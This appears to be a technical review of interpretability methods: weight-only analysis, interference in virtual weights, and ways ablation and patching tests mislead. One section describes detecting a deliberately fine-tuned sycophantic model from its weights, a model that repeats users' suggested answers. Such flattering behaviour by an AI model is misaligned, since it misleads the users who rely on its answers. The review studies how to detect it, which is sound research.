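By 2026, language models could work out for themselves what to compute from a set of weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks and found that it could tell what they had been trained to do. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Kundu repeated the core of the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained networks, adding controls and more attempts. Kundu wrote the grading rules for each experiment before the first call to the model.

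Claude received the weights and a description of the network's inputs and outputs, and wasn't allowed to run the network in these tests:

| Network and question | Correct | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing policies: which of the Atari games? | 14 of 20 | Breakout |
| Classic control policies: which task? | 13 of 40 | A benchmark with the same input and output shape |
| Image generators: circle, square or triangle? | 9 of 15 | Handwritten digits |
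| Character-level language models: which language? | 5 of 15 | English |
| The same language models: is the measured induction head among those named? | 15 of 15 | None |
| Pairs of fine-tuned models: which one is sycophantic? | 6 of 6 | None |

Many of these answers came from Claude's expectations about such networks. It said "English" for all 15 language-model runs, including those on Python code and romanized Japanese, so its five correct answers are not evidence that it could identify the language. In the control tasks, it chose the benchmark that matched the network's shape in 47 of 56 runs, including runs on copies with reordered hidden units. However, it recognized all ten untrained networks as untrained.

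A successful repair can also be misleading. Claude diagnosed a policy for driving a car up a hill as always pushing right, then edited the weights without testing them. All five edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%, but each built a textbook controller inside the network that overrode the trained units. The edits would have worked with almost any diagnosis, so their success is weak evidence that Claude had understood the original weights.

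### Finding copying heads without the vocabulary

The language-model test is the most directly relevant to weight-only scores. Kundu trained three transformers with four layers of six heads on Python, romanized Japanese and English. He then removed the embeddings, the unembedding and the final layer normalization, which makes the full OV circuit impossible to compute. Claude had to identify the induction heads and previous-token heads, and could do any arithmetic on the remaining matrices in a Python session.

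To get the correct answers, Kundu ran the complete models on random characters repeated twice and measured where each head attended. Each model had one clear induction head, in the last layer. Claude named it in every run, and every head Claude named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. For the Japanese model, Claude named only that head in all five runs. For the other two models, it usually added two or three heads from the same layer with scores between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with more than 0.5 for the clear induction head.

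Knowing that induction heads tend to be in later layers would help, but not enough to explain the ranking. Claude usually named four of the six last-layer heads for Python, three for English and one for Japanese. Picking the same number of heads at random from that layer would give the highest-scoring ones with probability 1/15, 1/20 and 1/6 respectively, or 1 in 1,800 for all three. This probability is a better measure of the evidence than the 15 correct runs, because five runs on the same weights with the same method are far from independent.

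Claude arrived at methods much like those in the earlier sections, although the prompt didn't suggest them. It multiplied out the QK and OV matrices of each head, examined their spectra, computed composition scores between heads, and compared those scores with those of random matrices. Composition scores were nearly useless for recovering the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, but here they helped find induction heads. The models here are much smaller, and the score also has its best record on K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads.

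In the same analysis, Claude never named the Python model's strongest previous-token head, L2H0, because it had concluded that previous-token heads must be in the first layer. Claude found the right previous-token heads in nine of ten runs on the other two models, where they were in the first layer.

Kundu used attention on random characters as the reference, so the result supports claims about where these heads attend. He didn't ablate the heads, and each of the three models came from a single training run.

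### Choosing the sycophantic model

For the sycophancy test, Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of models from Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model with 72 attention heads. Kundu trained both models in a pair on the same questions, each with a suggested answer from the user. One learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat the suggestion. Claude received both models' weights and their shared embedding matrix.

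Claude's method was close to a relation score. It computed each head's OV circuit and measured how strongly the head copied answer labels such as "A" or "3", compared with random tokens. In one model of each pair, some late heads copied labels far more strongly, and Claude correctly identified that model as the sycophant in all six runs. GPT-6 Astra had failed all four of its attempts at a similar test in the original study, though it may not have had the embedding matrix this method requires.

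Claude also had to locate the difference in the network, but its answers to this part failed the test Kundu had set in advance. To pass, a head had to give the user's suggestion at least twice as much attention in the sycophantic model as in the honest model, and at least 0.10 more. The heads Claude named from the weights (L17H3, L17H2 and L16H3) gave it about 0.08, compared with 0.01–0.03 in the honest models, so they met only the first condition.

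When Claude could also look at attention patterns on prompts it wrote itself, it named different heads, L12H1 and L11H2, which passed the attention test in all six runs. This isn't a fair comparison of the two kinds of evidence, because Claude chose these heads by attention, which is also what the test measures. It had chosen the first group for what their OV matrices copy, which an attention test can't confirm or refute. Without an ablation, we don't know whether either group makes the model sycophantic.

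Kundu interprets the six correct choices cautiously. There were only three pairs, and both attempts on a pair named the same head, so he counts the result as three out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight. The task also suited a weight-only method unusually well. About half of the multiple-choice questions used letters as labels and half used digits, and if a model is trained to repeat one of eight labels, the copying is likely to be visible in its OV circuits. The honest models did no better than chance on these questions, so Claude distinguished a model that copies the user from one that doesn't, rather than from one that reasons well.

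## Large weights with no useful effect in a one-layer transformer

In Kundu's sycophancy test, Claude identified the sycophantic models from a few OV circuit entries that link an answer label to its own logit. Each such entry is a virtual weight, the direct linear effect of one unit on another. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic examined how far researchers can trust single virtual weights. They multiplied out all the matrices of a small transformer and measured how individual virtual weights affect its predictions. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

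### How a useless weight becomes large

The cause is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is any property of the text that the network represents with a direction. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so a component that writes to one also affects others.

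Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions and the model has to predict three tokens. The unembedding reads "E" from the first coordinate and "T" from the second. No perpendicular direction is left for "utions", so training puts it halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71). In capitalized text, "IN" should raise both "E" and "T", so it writes (1, 1):

```
"IN" → "E":        1×1    + 1×0     =  1
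"IN" → "T":        1×0    + 1×1     =  1
"IN" → "utions":   1×0.71 + 1×0.71  =  1.42
```

The largest weight, which connects "IN" to "utions", serves no purpose. Training can't remove it without changing how "IN" affects "E" and "T", or how the model predicts "utions" elsewhere. The weight does little damage if other parts of the model make "utions" less likely whenever "IN" appears.

Chris Olah gave a general formula for this in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Let W*_ij be the weight that a network with unlimited dimensions would have from feature i to feature j. Once both layers share fewer dimensions, the weight we observe from feature k to feature l is roughly

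```
V_kl  =  Σ_ij  W*_ij · (u_i · u_k) · (v_j · v_l)
```

where the u's are the directions of the source features and the v's those of the target features. If two sources overlap by 0.5 and two targets by 0.4, a fifth of one weight leaks into the other. Olah noted that the leak can also be helpful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) makes a similar point about features, which can reinforce one another through their overlap if they tend to occur together. An unexpected weight is therefore not necessarily a harmful one.

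### A network with known weights

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these weights by training small networks to imitate a hand-written rule. In the more realistic version, the rule connects 128 inputs to 128 outputs through about 205 non-zero weights. The trained network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions and has 16,384 virtual weights, nearly all of them between units that the rule doesn't connect. Many of these unwanted weights were as large as real ones, so no cut-off on size could separate the two groups.

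Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and the ideal weight, which requires knowing the ideal. The second is based on how removing the weight changes the loss. Turner and colleagues use the second, and count a virtual weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behavior.

Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as preliminary, and they doubt the 2023 formula's assumption that weights always combine by addition. Suppose a network has to double two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both, but the formula adds the two contributions and gives 4.

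### Weighting by coactivation

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already encountered this problem in a larger model. In *Circuit Tracing*, they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features that are rarely active. The virtual weight between two features depends on how well the directions one writes match the direction the other reads. For 1,000 features, they checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together in that text. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive, because more text might reveal cases in which those weights matter.

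They tried to filter out interference by multiplying each virtual weight V_ij by a statistic of how the source i and the target j activate together. With a for activation and E for the average over text, the two versions are:

```
ERA    =  V_ij · E[ a_i · 1(a_j > 0) ]
TWERA  =  V_ij · E[ a_i · a_j ] / E[ a_j ]
```

ERA (expected residual attribution) is the source feature's average direct input to the target feature while the target is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, emphasizes moments when the target is strongly active. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest raw weights were connections to unrelated concepts. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept a sensible connection to a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

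Neither score detects inhibition. If one feature reliably prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so both scores are zero however important the connection is. Ameisen and colleagues found a circuit like this, in which features for well-known people and things suppress features for "can't answer".

TWERA can also rank a tiny weight highly when the two features it connects are often active together. *Circuit Insights* (2025) criticizes TWERA for depending on the dataset as well as the weights. The same model can have different TWERA values on different text, so TWERA, like ERA, isn't a weight-only score.

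### A transformer written out as virtual weights

Turner and colleagues chose a model small enough that they could measure how its virtual weights affect the output, instead of relying on coactivation. The model has one layer with four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and 2.9 million parameters in total. It has no layer normalization or biases. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English and code.

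To get more interpretable units than the MLP's neurons, they trained a transcoder with 4,096 features. They then multiplied out every connection between the tokens, the 1,024 positions, the features and the logits. The result is six families of virtual weights (tokens and positions both count as "tokens" in the names):

| Family | What each weight describes | Millions of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | Direct effect of the current token on a logit | 21.0 |
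| Tokens→Features | Direct effect of the current token on a feature | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | Effect of a feature on a logit | 16.8 |
| QK | How strongly one token attends to another, for each head | 104.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | Effect of an attended token on a logit, for each head | 83.9 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | Effect of an attended token on a feature, for each head | 83.9 |

The fifth family consists of the four heads' full OV circuits, with extra columns for positions. As in the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, these circuits describe exactly what the heads write to the logits.

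Together, the families contain about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of parameters that determine them. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, they reproduce the original model's output exactly. Turner and colleagues could therefore remove one virtual weight without changing any of the others, which no edit to the original parameters can do.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

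They measured two things about a weight. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output, for better or worse. They estimated this as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight, using a second-order approximation:

```
effectiveness(w)  =  ½ · E[ Var_p(a) ]
```

Here a lists the weight's effect on every logit, and Var_p is the variance of those effects when each token counts in proportion to its predicted probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the softmax ignores such a change. (The matrix behind this variance is the Fisher information matrix, so Turner and colleagues call the measure Fisher effectiveness.)

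A weight that affects only the logit of token j has a simpler formula. If s is the activation of the source and p_j the probability of the token, then

```
effectiveness(w)  =  ½ · w² · E[ s² · p_j · (1 − p_j) ]
```

Suppose one weight adds 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.000001, and another adds 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.2. Whenever their source is present, the first contributes ½ × 9 × 0.000001, or 0.0000045, and the second contributes ½ × 1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. The smaller weight is nearly 18,000 times as effective because the larger one promotes a token that has almost no chance of being predicted.

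Helpfulness is the average change in loss when the weight is removed. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For weights that go straight to a logit, the exact formula is

```
helpfulness(w)  =  E[ log(1 − p_j · (1 − e^(−s·w)))  +  s·w · 1(j is the next token) ]
```

For the other families, Turner and colleagues had to rerun the model, which takes a lot of compute. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so it takes a lot of text to determine even the sign of its average effect. They calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight, using about 537 million tokens, but estimated helpfulness only for selected examples and random samples.

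### "IN" and "utions"

The example comes from a capitalized paper title containing the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict "E" after "IN". No single path through the model ranks "E" first. The direct path from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely" and the MLP to "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because it gets a fairly high score from all three.

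The largest virtual weight from "IN" in the direct path raises the logit of "utions". The helpfulness formula shows that this weight cannot help on the training data. The second term is always zero because "utions" never follows "IN" in that data. The first term is negative because w is positive, which makes the term the logarithm of a number below 1. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss at every occurrence of "IN", if only slightly.

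The effect is small because other paths push "utions" down. The weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case continuations.

This example involves only tokens and logits, so badly chosen transcoder features can't explain it. It is good evidence that the largest entry in a row of a trained model's virtual weights can be useless. Training would also do little to fix the kind of harm this entry does.

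The other weights from "IN" show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Their typical magnitude is about a third of the largest, but their median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. Effectiveness ranges over ten orders of magnitude, with no obvious gap between effective and ineffective weights.

### Features that are easier or harder to read

Raw weights sometimes work very well. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights lower tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

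A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages is less readable. Its largest raw weights are for tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones near the top.

Another feature activates strongly only on newlines, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code. The direct weights into it are confusing at first, because the largest positive ones come from positions in the text and the newline token has only a weak positive weight. Judging by these weights, the feature seems to mainly track position.

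But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two inputs nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other in 271 contexts and got a slope of −0.993, with an r² of 0.912. Together they add a roughly constant amount, at most about 30% of what the feature needs to activate. Someone who looked at only one input would have misread the feature.

The most effective weights are more informative, and include strong negative weights from spaces and other whitespace tokens and a weak positive weight from the newline. Newlines and other whitespace get similar input through attention, mainly from nearby pieces of code such as "public" and ");". That input is enough to activate the feature on a newline, but on a space the negative weight usually cancels it. The feature therefore detects code through attention, while its direct weights keep it from activating on the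 wrong tokens.

### How many weights the model needs

To see whether this pattern holds across the model, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights, chosen to cover the whole range of effectiveness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at all sizes of virtual weight. They were also mixed in the middle of the effectiveness range, but only helpful weights were at the very top. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample, a gap that did not appear consistently for raw size.

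They then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

(The paper rounds the last figure to 0.1 in its summary.) A model that assigned equal probability to every token would have a loss of 8.32 nats, compared with 3.38 for this one. Removing 70% of the weights therefore eliminates about 0.2% of that improvement, and removing 85% eliminates about 1.4%.

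Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level of pruning. Turner and colleagues repeated the comparison within each family and found one exception, the negative weights from features to logits. This is probably because the effectiveness formula uses the token's probability with the weight in place. Suppose a weight of −5 holds a token's probability at 0.001. Removing the weight would raise the probability to about 0.13, and the true KL divergence is about 0.13 nats. The formula gives ½ × 25 × 0.001, or about 0.012, so it underestimates the weight's effect by a factor of ten. ERA and TWERA have a similar problem with inhibition.

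Pruning 85% of the weights still doesn't leave a readable model, because about 50 million remain, 17 times the original number of parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, roughly the original number, seriously damages the model.

A better measure probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many only barely. Keeping 90% of the sample's total helpfulness takes 2.4% of the weights, while keeping 99% takes 13.6%. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together may have quite different effects.

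Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, make the same objection to the 2025 toy model, which used single removals as its reference. They rebuilt the model, this time keeping the compressing matrix fixed during training, and learned a ranking of the weights by removing many at once. This ranking picked out useful sets of weights much better than raw size, ERA or TWERA did. Pruning some of the interference even lowered the network's loss. The result is promising, but the toy network has only 16,384 virtual weights, compared with 331 million in the transformer.

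Turner and colleagues suspect the units are the problem. The same computation may need many weights between individual tokens but only a few between groups such as languages or parts of speech. Some of their transcoder features also respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. They don't know whether better units would make the model sparse enough to read. The model was still improving when training stopped, so longer training could change how much interference it has.

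Another option is to train models to have few nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary ones with a similar loss. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match what the models compute.

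### Scores that add up every entry

Most of the scores in the earlier sections combine all the entries of a matrix, useful or not. The effectiveness formula makes it possible to see what this does to a Frobenius norm. For a head's full OV circuit, write w_jk for the effect of attending to token k on the logit of token j, and c_jk for the average of s²·p_j·(1 − p_j):

```
squared Frobenius norm      =      Σ  w_jk²
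sum of effectiveness        =  ½ · Σ  c_jk · w_jk²
```

The norm is what we would get if c were the same for every pair of tokens, which would require the head to attend to all tokens equally and all next tokens to be equally plausible. In practice, c varies widely. In the direct path from "IN", c must be at least about a thousand times smaller for "utions" than for the most effective target, because the weight to "utions" is larger but its effectiveness is a thousandth as great. "utions" still contributes more to the norm than any other target.

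Composition scores use norms over the residual stream instead of over tokens, but they have the same problem. Weighting a matrix by its inputs, as in the section on distance to the identity, corrects only for the source, so it would not distinguish the weights for "utions" and "E", which have the same source.

A sum of signed entries should be less sensitive to interference than a norm, because random positive and negative amounts mostly cancel in the sum, while a norm squares them before adding. The numerator of the copying score is the sum of the diagonal, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. If interference adds a random amount of typical size 1 to each of 4,096 entries, those amounts typically sum to about 64. A consistent copying effect of only 0.1 per token adds up to about 410, so it would be clear in the total even though it would be very hard to see in any single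 entry.

This may partly explain why copying scores have agreed with behavior better than composition scores. The calculation is optimistic, though, because interference in a low-rank matrix isn't independent across entries. Interference can also add eigenvalues that increase the denominator of the copying score and pull the score towards zero.

A high total doesn't make individual entries trustworthy, either. Elhelo and Geva described heads using the five tokens that each input raised most. A list like that for "IN" in the direct path would begin with "utions". If the interference happened to fall on related words, a reader could easily see a pattern that the model never uses.

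Turner and colleagues didn't compute copying or composition scores for their four heads, so nobody knows how much interference changes those scores in this model. They have already measured the effectiveness of every entry in the OV circuits. Computing the copying scores before and after setting the least effective 70% of entries to zero would show how much the scores depend on weights the model doesn't need.

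## When the causal test is the one that misleads

A weight-only score could be right even when an ablation disagrees with it, although the earlier sections mostly treated the causal test as the standard. The ablation may contain a bug, or it may test a different claim from the one the score is about.

### Ablating the wrong numbers

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang's October 2026 audit of head ablation in GPT-2 small, began with a bug in existing code. To remove a head, the code zeroed 64 of the 768 entries in the attention layer's output. W_O had already mixed the layer's 12 heads, so the code deleted a small part of every head's output and left most of the target head's output in place.

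Huang compared this with a correct ablation, which zeroes the head's 64 values before they reach W_O. In the test task, the model reads four random words, then the first three again, and must produce the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects of the two ablations correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001.

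A weight-only score that perfectly predicted the correct effects would thus have had a correlation of 0.057 with the faulty ones. The bug is easy to miss because the faulty code runs without errors and still changes the model's predictions.

### Damage that the measure can't register

Even a correct ablation is uninformative if the metric cannot reflect its effect. GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of Huang's addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the copying task it scored 99.5%, so accuracy could fall, but a head can matter a good deal without changing which word the model ranks first.

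Log-probability avoids both problems. On the copying task, the correct word had an average log-probability of −0.83, or a typical probability of about 44%. Ablating one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.41 on average, which reduces the typical probability to about 29%. At 29%, the correct word could easily still be the most probable one.

Huang picked these five heads using half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the ranking isn't just noise. Huang also drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029, and 1,000 sets matched by layer, whose average effect was 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.41.

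This is good evidence that the five heads (L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3 and L11H0) matter for the task, but not that they do the copying. The task is a classic case for induction, yet the five include neither of the main induction heads from the IOI circuit, L5H5 and L6H9. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. When Huang subtracted the heads' effects on the addition problems, the evidence that they mattered more than random heads was only suggestive (p = 0.078), and it was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

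If L5H5 had a high copying score, its absence from this list would be poor evidence against the score, because the list may partly measure which heads disrupt the model in general.

### Zero or mean

Some of that disruption may come from the zeros themselves, as Huang acknowledges. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

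To reduce spoofing, they used gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's output. For the median component of GPT-2 small on IOI, this constant did 11.1% of the damage that zero did and 33.0% of the damage that the mean did. No constant carries information about the input, so the extra damage from zero or the mean must come from spoofing.

The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared other methods with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on a sentence with different names. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for the optimal constant. Counterfactual ablation isn't ground truth either. A weight-only score could look much better or worse depending on which of these rankings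 we compare it with.

Switching from zero ablation to mean ablation can reverse which of two heads appears more important. Suppose head A always adds between 4.9 and 5.1 along some direction, with an average of 5, and head B adds between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. Zeroing A shifts the residual stream by about 5, while zeroing B shifts it by at most 1. Mean ablation shifts it by at most 0.1 for A and 1 for B. If damage grows with the size of the shift, A is the more important head under zero ablation and B under mean ablation.

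How much this matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports both kinds of ablation for the individual units that respond most to grammatical errors. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where units average close to zero, the effects of the two ablations correlated at 0.988 or higher. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose units often have averages far from zero. The low correlation in GPT-2 is awkward because much of the evidence about weight-only scores comes from that model.

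The two methods can also agree for attention heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that replacing the outputs of five selected heads in Llama 3.1 8B with zeros lowered its performance on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, by 40.6%. Replacing them with means lowered it by 36.3%. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

In *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, the researchers chose zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation they tried often barely separated their groups of heads. Zero ablation is a reasonable way to test what happens when a group is completely off. But the clearer separation may come from removing the heads' constant outputs, which have little to do with what they compute on a particular input. Mean ablation is usually better for judging a copying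 score, because a copying head's output changes with the attended token.

### When either head is enough

A head can also copy exactly as its weights predict, yet removing it can have no measurable effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) traces this to interaction effects, which arise when a head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

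Take the earlier case of two heads, A and B, either of which can supply what a later component needs. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if the component gets the correct name and 0 if it doesn't:

```
                  B clean    B corrupted
A clean              3            3
A corrupted          3            0
```

Noising A (from top left to bottom left) has an effect of 0, and so does noising B, so a researcher who ablates heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising A (from bottom right to top right) has an effect of 3. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

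```
noising effect  =  denoising effect  +  interaction

interaction  =  Y(both clean) − Y(only A clean) − Y(only B clean) + Y(neither)
             =  3 − 3 − 3 + 0
             =  −3
```

Noising both heads together has an effect of 3, although their separate effects add up to 0. If the later component needs both heads, the sum is too large instead. Noising either head alone then has an effect of 3, so the separate effects add up to 6, but noising both together still has an effect of only 3.

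In a real model, "B" stands for everything that bypasses the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is limited by how much the change of prompt alters the head, how much it alters B, and how far the later layers depart from simply adding the two. The interaction is small when the prompts are very similar. In GPT-2 small, noising and denoising ranked the heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task where the prompts differ in one word. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15.

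No weight-only score can agree closely with both the noising and denoising rankings when they disagree this much. If the correlation between them is 0.15, a third ranking can have a correlation of at most about 0.76 with both. A score that matched the noising results perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.15 with the denoising results.

Small artificial models are a poor guide to the size of the problem. Researchers test interpretability methods on transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also checked 129 of these transformers and found practically no interaction in 99 of them.

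On IOI with unrelated names, noising and denoising each miss different parts of the circuit:

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Rank by noising | Rank by denoising |
|---|---|---|
| L9H9 (name mover) | 12 | 1 |
| The four backup heads that behave most like name movers | 15–128 | 4–12 |
| The nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads | 2–26 | 19–139 |

L9H9 has a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281, so its noising effect is only 0.294. The nine heads in the last row have the opposite problem. They detect a repeated name or pass that information on, but the corrupted prompt repeats no name, so restoring one of them alone has little effect.

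Patching many heads at once doesn't avoid interactions either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 26 heads of the circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75, but when they patched all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. With the circuit gone, the other 118 heads on balance push the logits toward the wrong name, so patching them too restores some of the logit difference.

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence on context in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers scaled each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trained the gates to improve the model's predictions, using ten random seeds per task. On a syntax task, fewer than 2% of heads counted as helpful in every run, but 68–73% did in at least one. On math problems, 18–38% counted as helpful in every run. Some of the variation between runs may come from how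 the gates were trained, but we would expect such variation if many different sets of heads can perform the same task.

### A patch that works through an unused direction

Interactions can hide a head that matters. Patching a single direction can do the reverse and produce an effect through something the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

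```
h = (x, 0, x)            y = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x
```

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the signal. Suppose we patch along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the x = 5 run. The patch succeeds without changing the third unit because the difference in the first unit between the two runs makes the second unit nonzero.

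They found the same thing in GPT-2 small with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has the desired effect. The aim was to switch the signal for which name comes first in an IOI sentence. In the table, 100% means that the patch wiped out the model's preference for the correct name on average:

| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
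|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part of it that the next matrices read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. In the residual stream, where the next matrices are the name movers' query matrices, all three patches work. Here, the weights therefore provide a check on the causal test. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so it must ignore at least 2,304 dimensions, giving a search over directions many dimensions to exploit. Makelov and colleagues even found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

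In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They apply the same test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along that part keeps only 20% of the effect. With the numbers above, the output would be 1.8 instead of 5.

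Their figure depends on not rescaling this shorter vector. Patching along a line normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the output 5 again, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because the toy network has a single output, and the part of any starting direction that affects that output always lies along (0, 2, 1). The toy example explains the effect well, but it can't show whether the test works.

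Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. The MLP patch made the model switch names only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components normally share such a signal, so one of them rarely changes the answer alone. They also reported similar effects for factual recall, but Wu and colleagues point out that each of those directions was trained on a single pair of facts and so probably wouldn't generalize.

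Part of the dispute is about words, since Wu and colleagues are happy to call such a direction a discovery about the network. The patch does show that the direction can influence the answer. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction on ordinary sentences, and the failed patch of the whole MLP suggests that it doesn't. (The MLP could also contain two signals that normally cancel, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely.)

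Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, that whether an unnatural activation is harmful depends on the claim. They show that common interventions often produce such activations. For example, if all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate pathways that natural inputs never use.

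To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. When Liu and Chen trained DAS to switch between "he" and "she", it usually found the planted pathways. For pathways that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of successful patches got more than half of their effect through the planted pathway. Two common measures of how far a patched activation is from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying these cases.

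The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. In GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. In one grammar test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal in that test. Their method often misses pathways that keep every neuron within its normal range, so the true share of misleading patches could be higher.

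### Heads that a task needs but that don't carry it

A correct ablation can still lead to a wrong description of what an attention head does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested how well three common kinds of evidence support such a description: removing the head damages the task, the task the model is doing can be decoded from the head's output, and restoring that output repairs the damage. If the head carries an operation such as addition, moving its output into a subtraction prompt should make the model add.

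In one case, zeroing five selected heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the log-probability of the correct answer to questions about clock times by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the output of the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then moved L0H0's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209.

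The head's output apparently carries something general about the prompt rather than addition specifically, because a control prompt with the same operation as the target also produced a rise, of 1.338. None of the other heads Quirke tested this way passed either, and in several the transfer had almost no effect.

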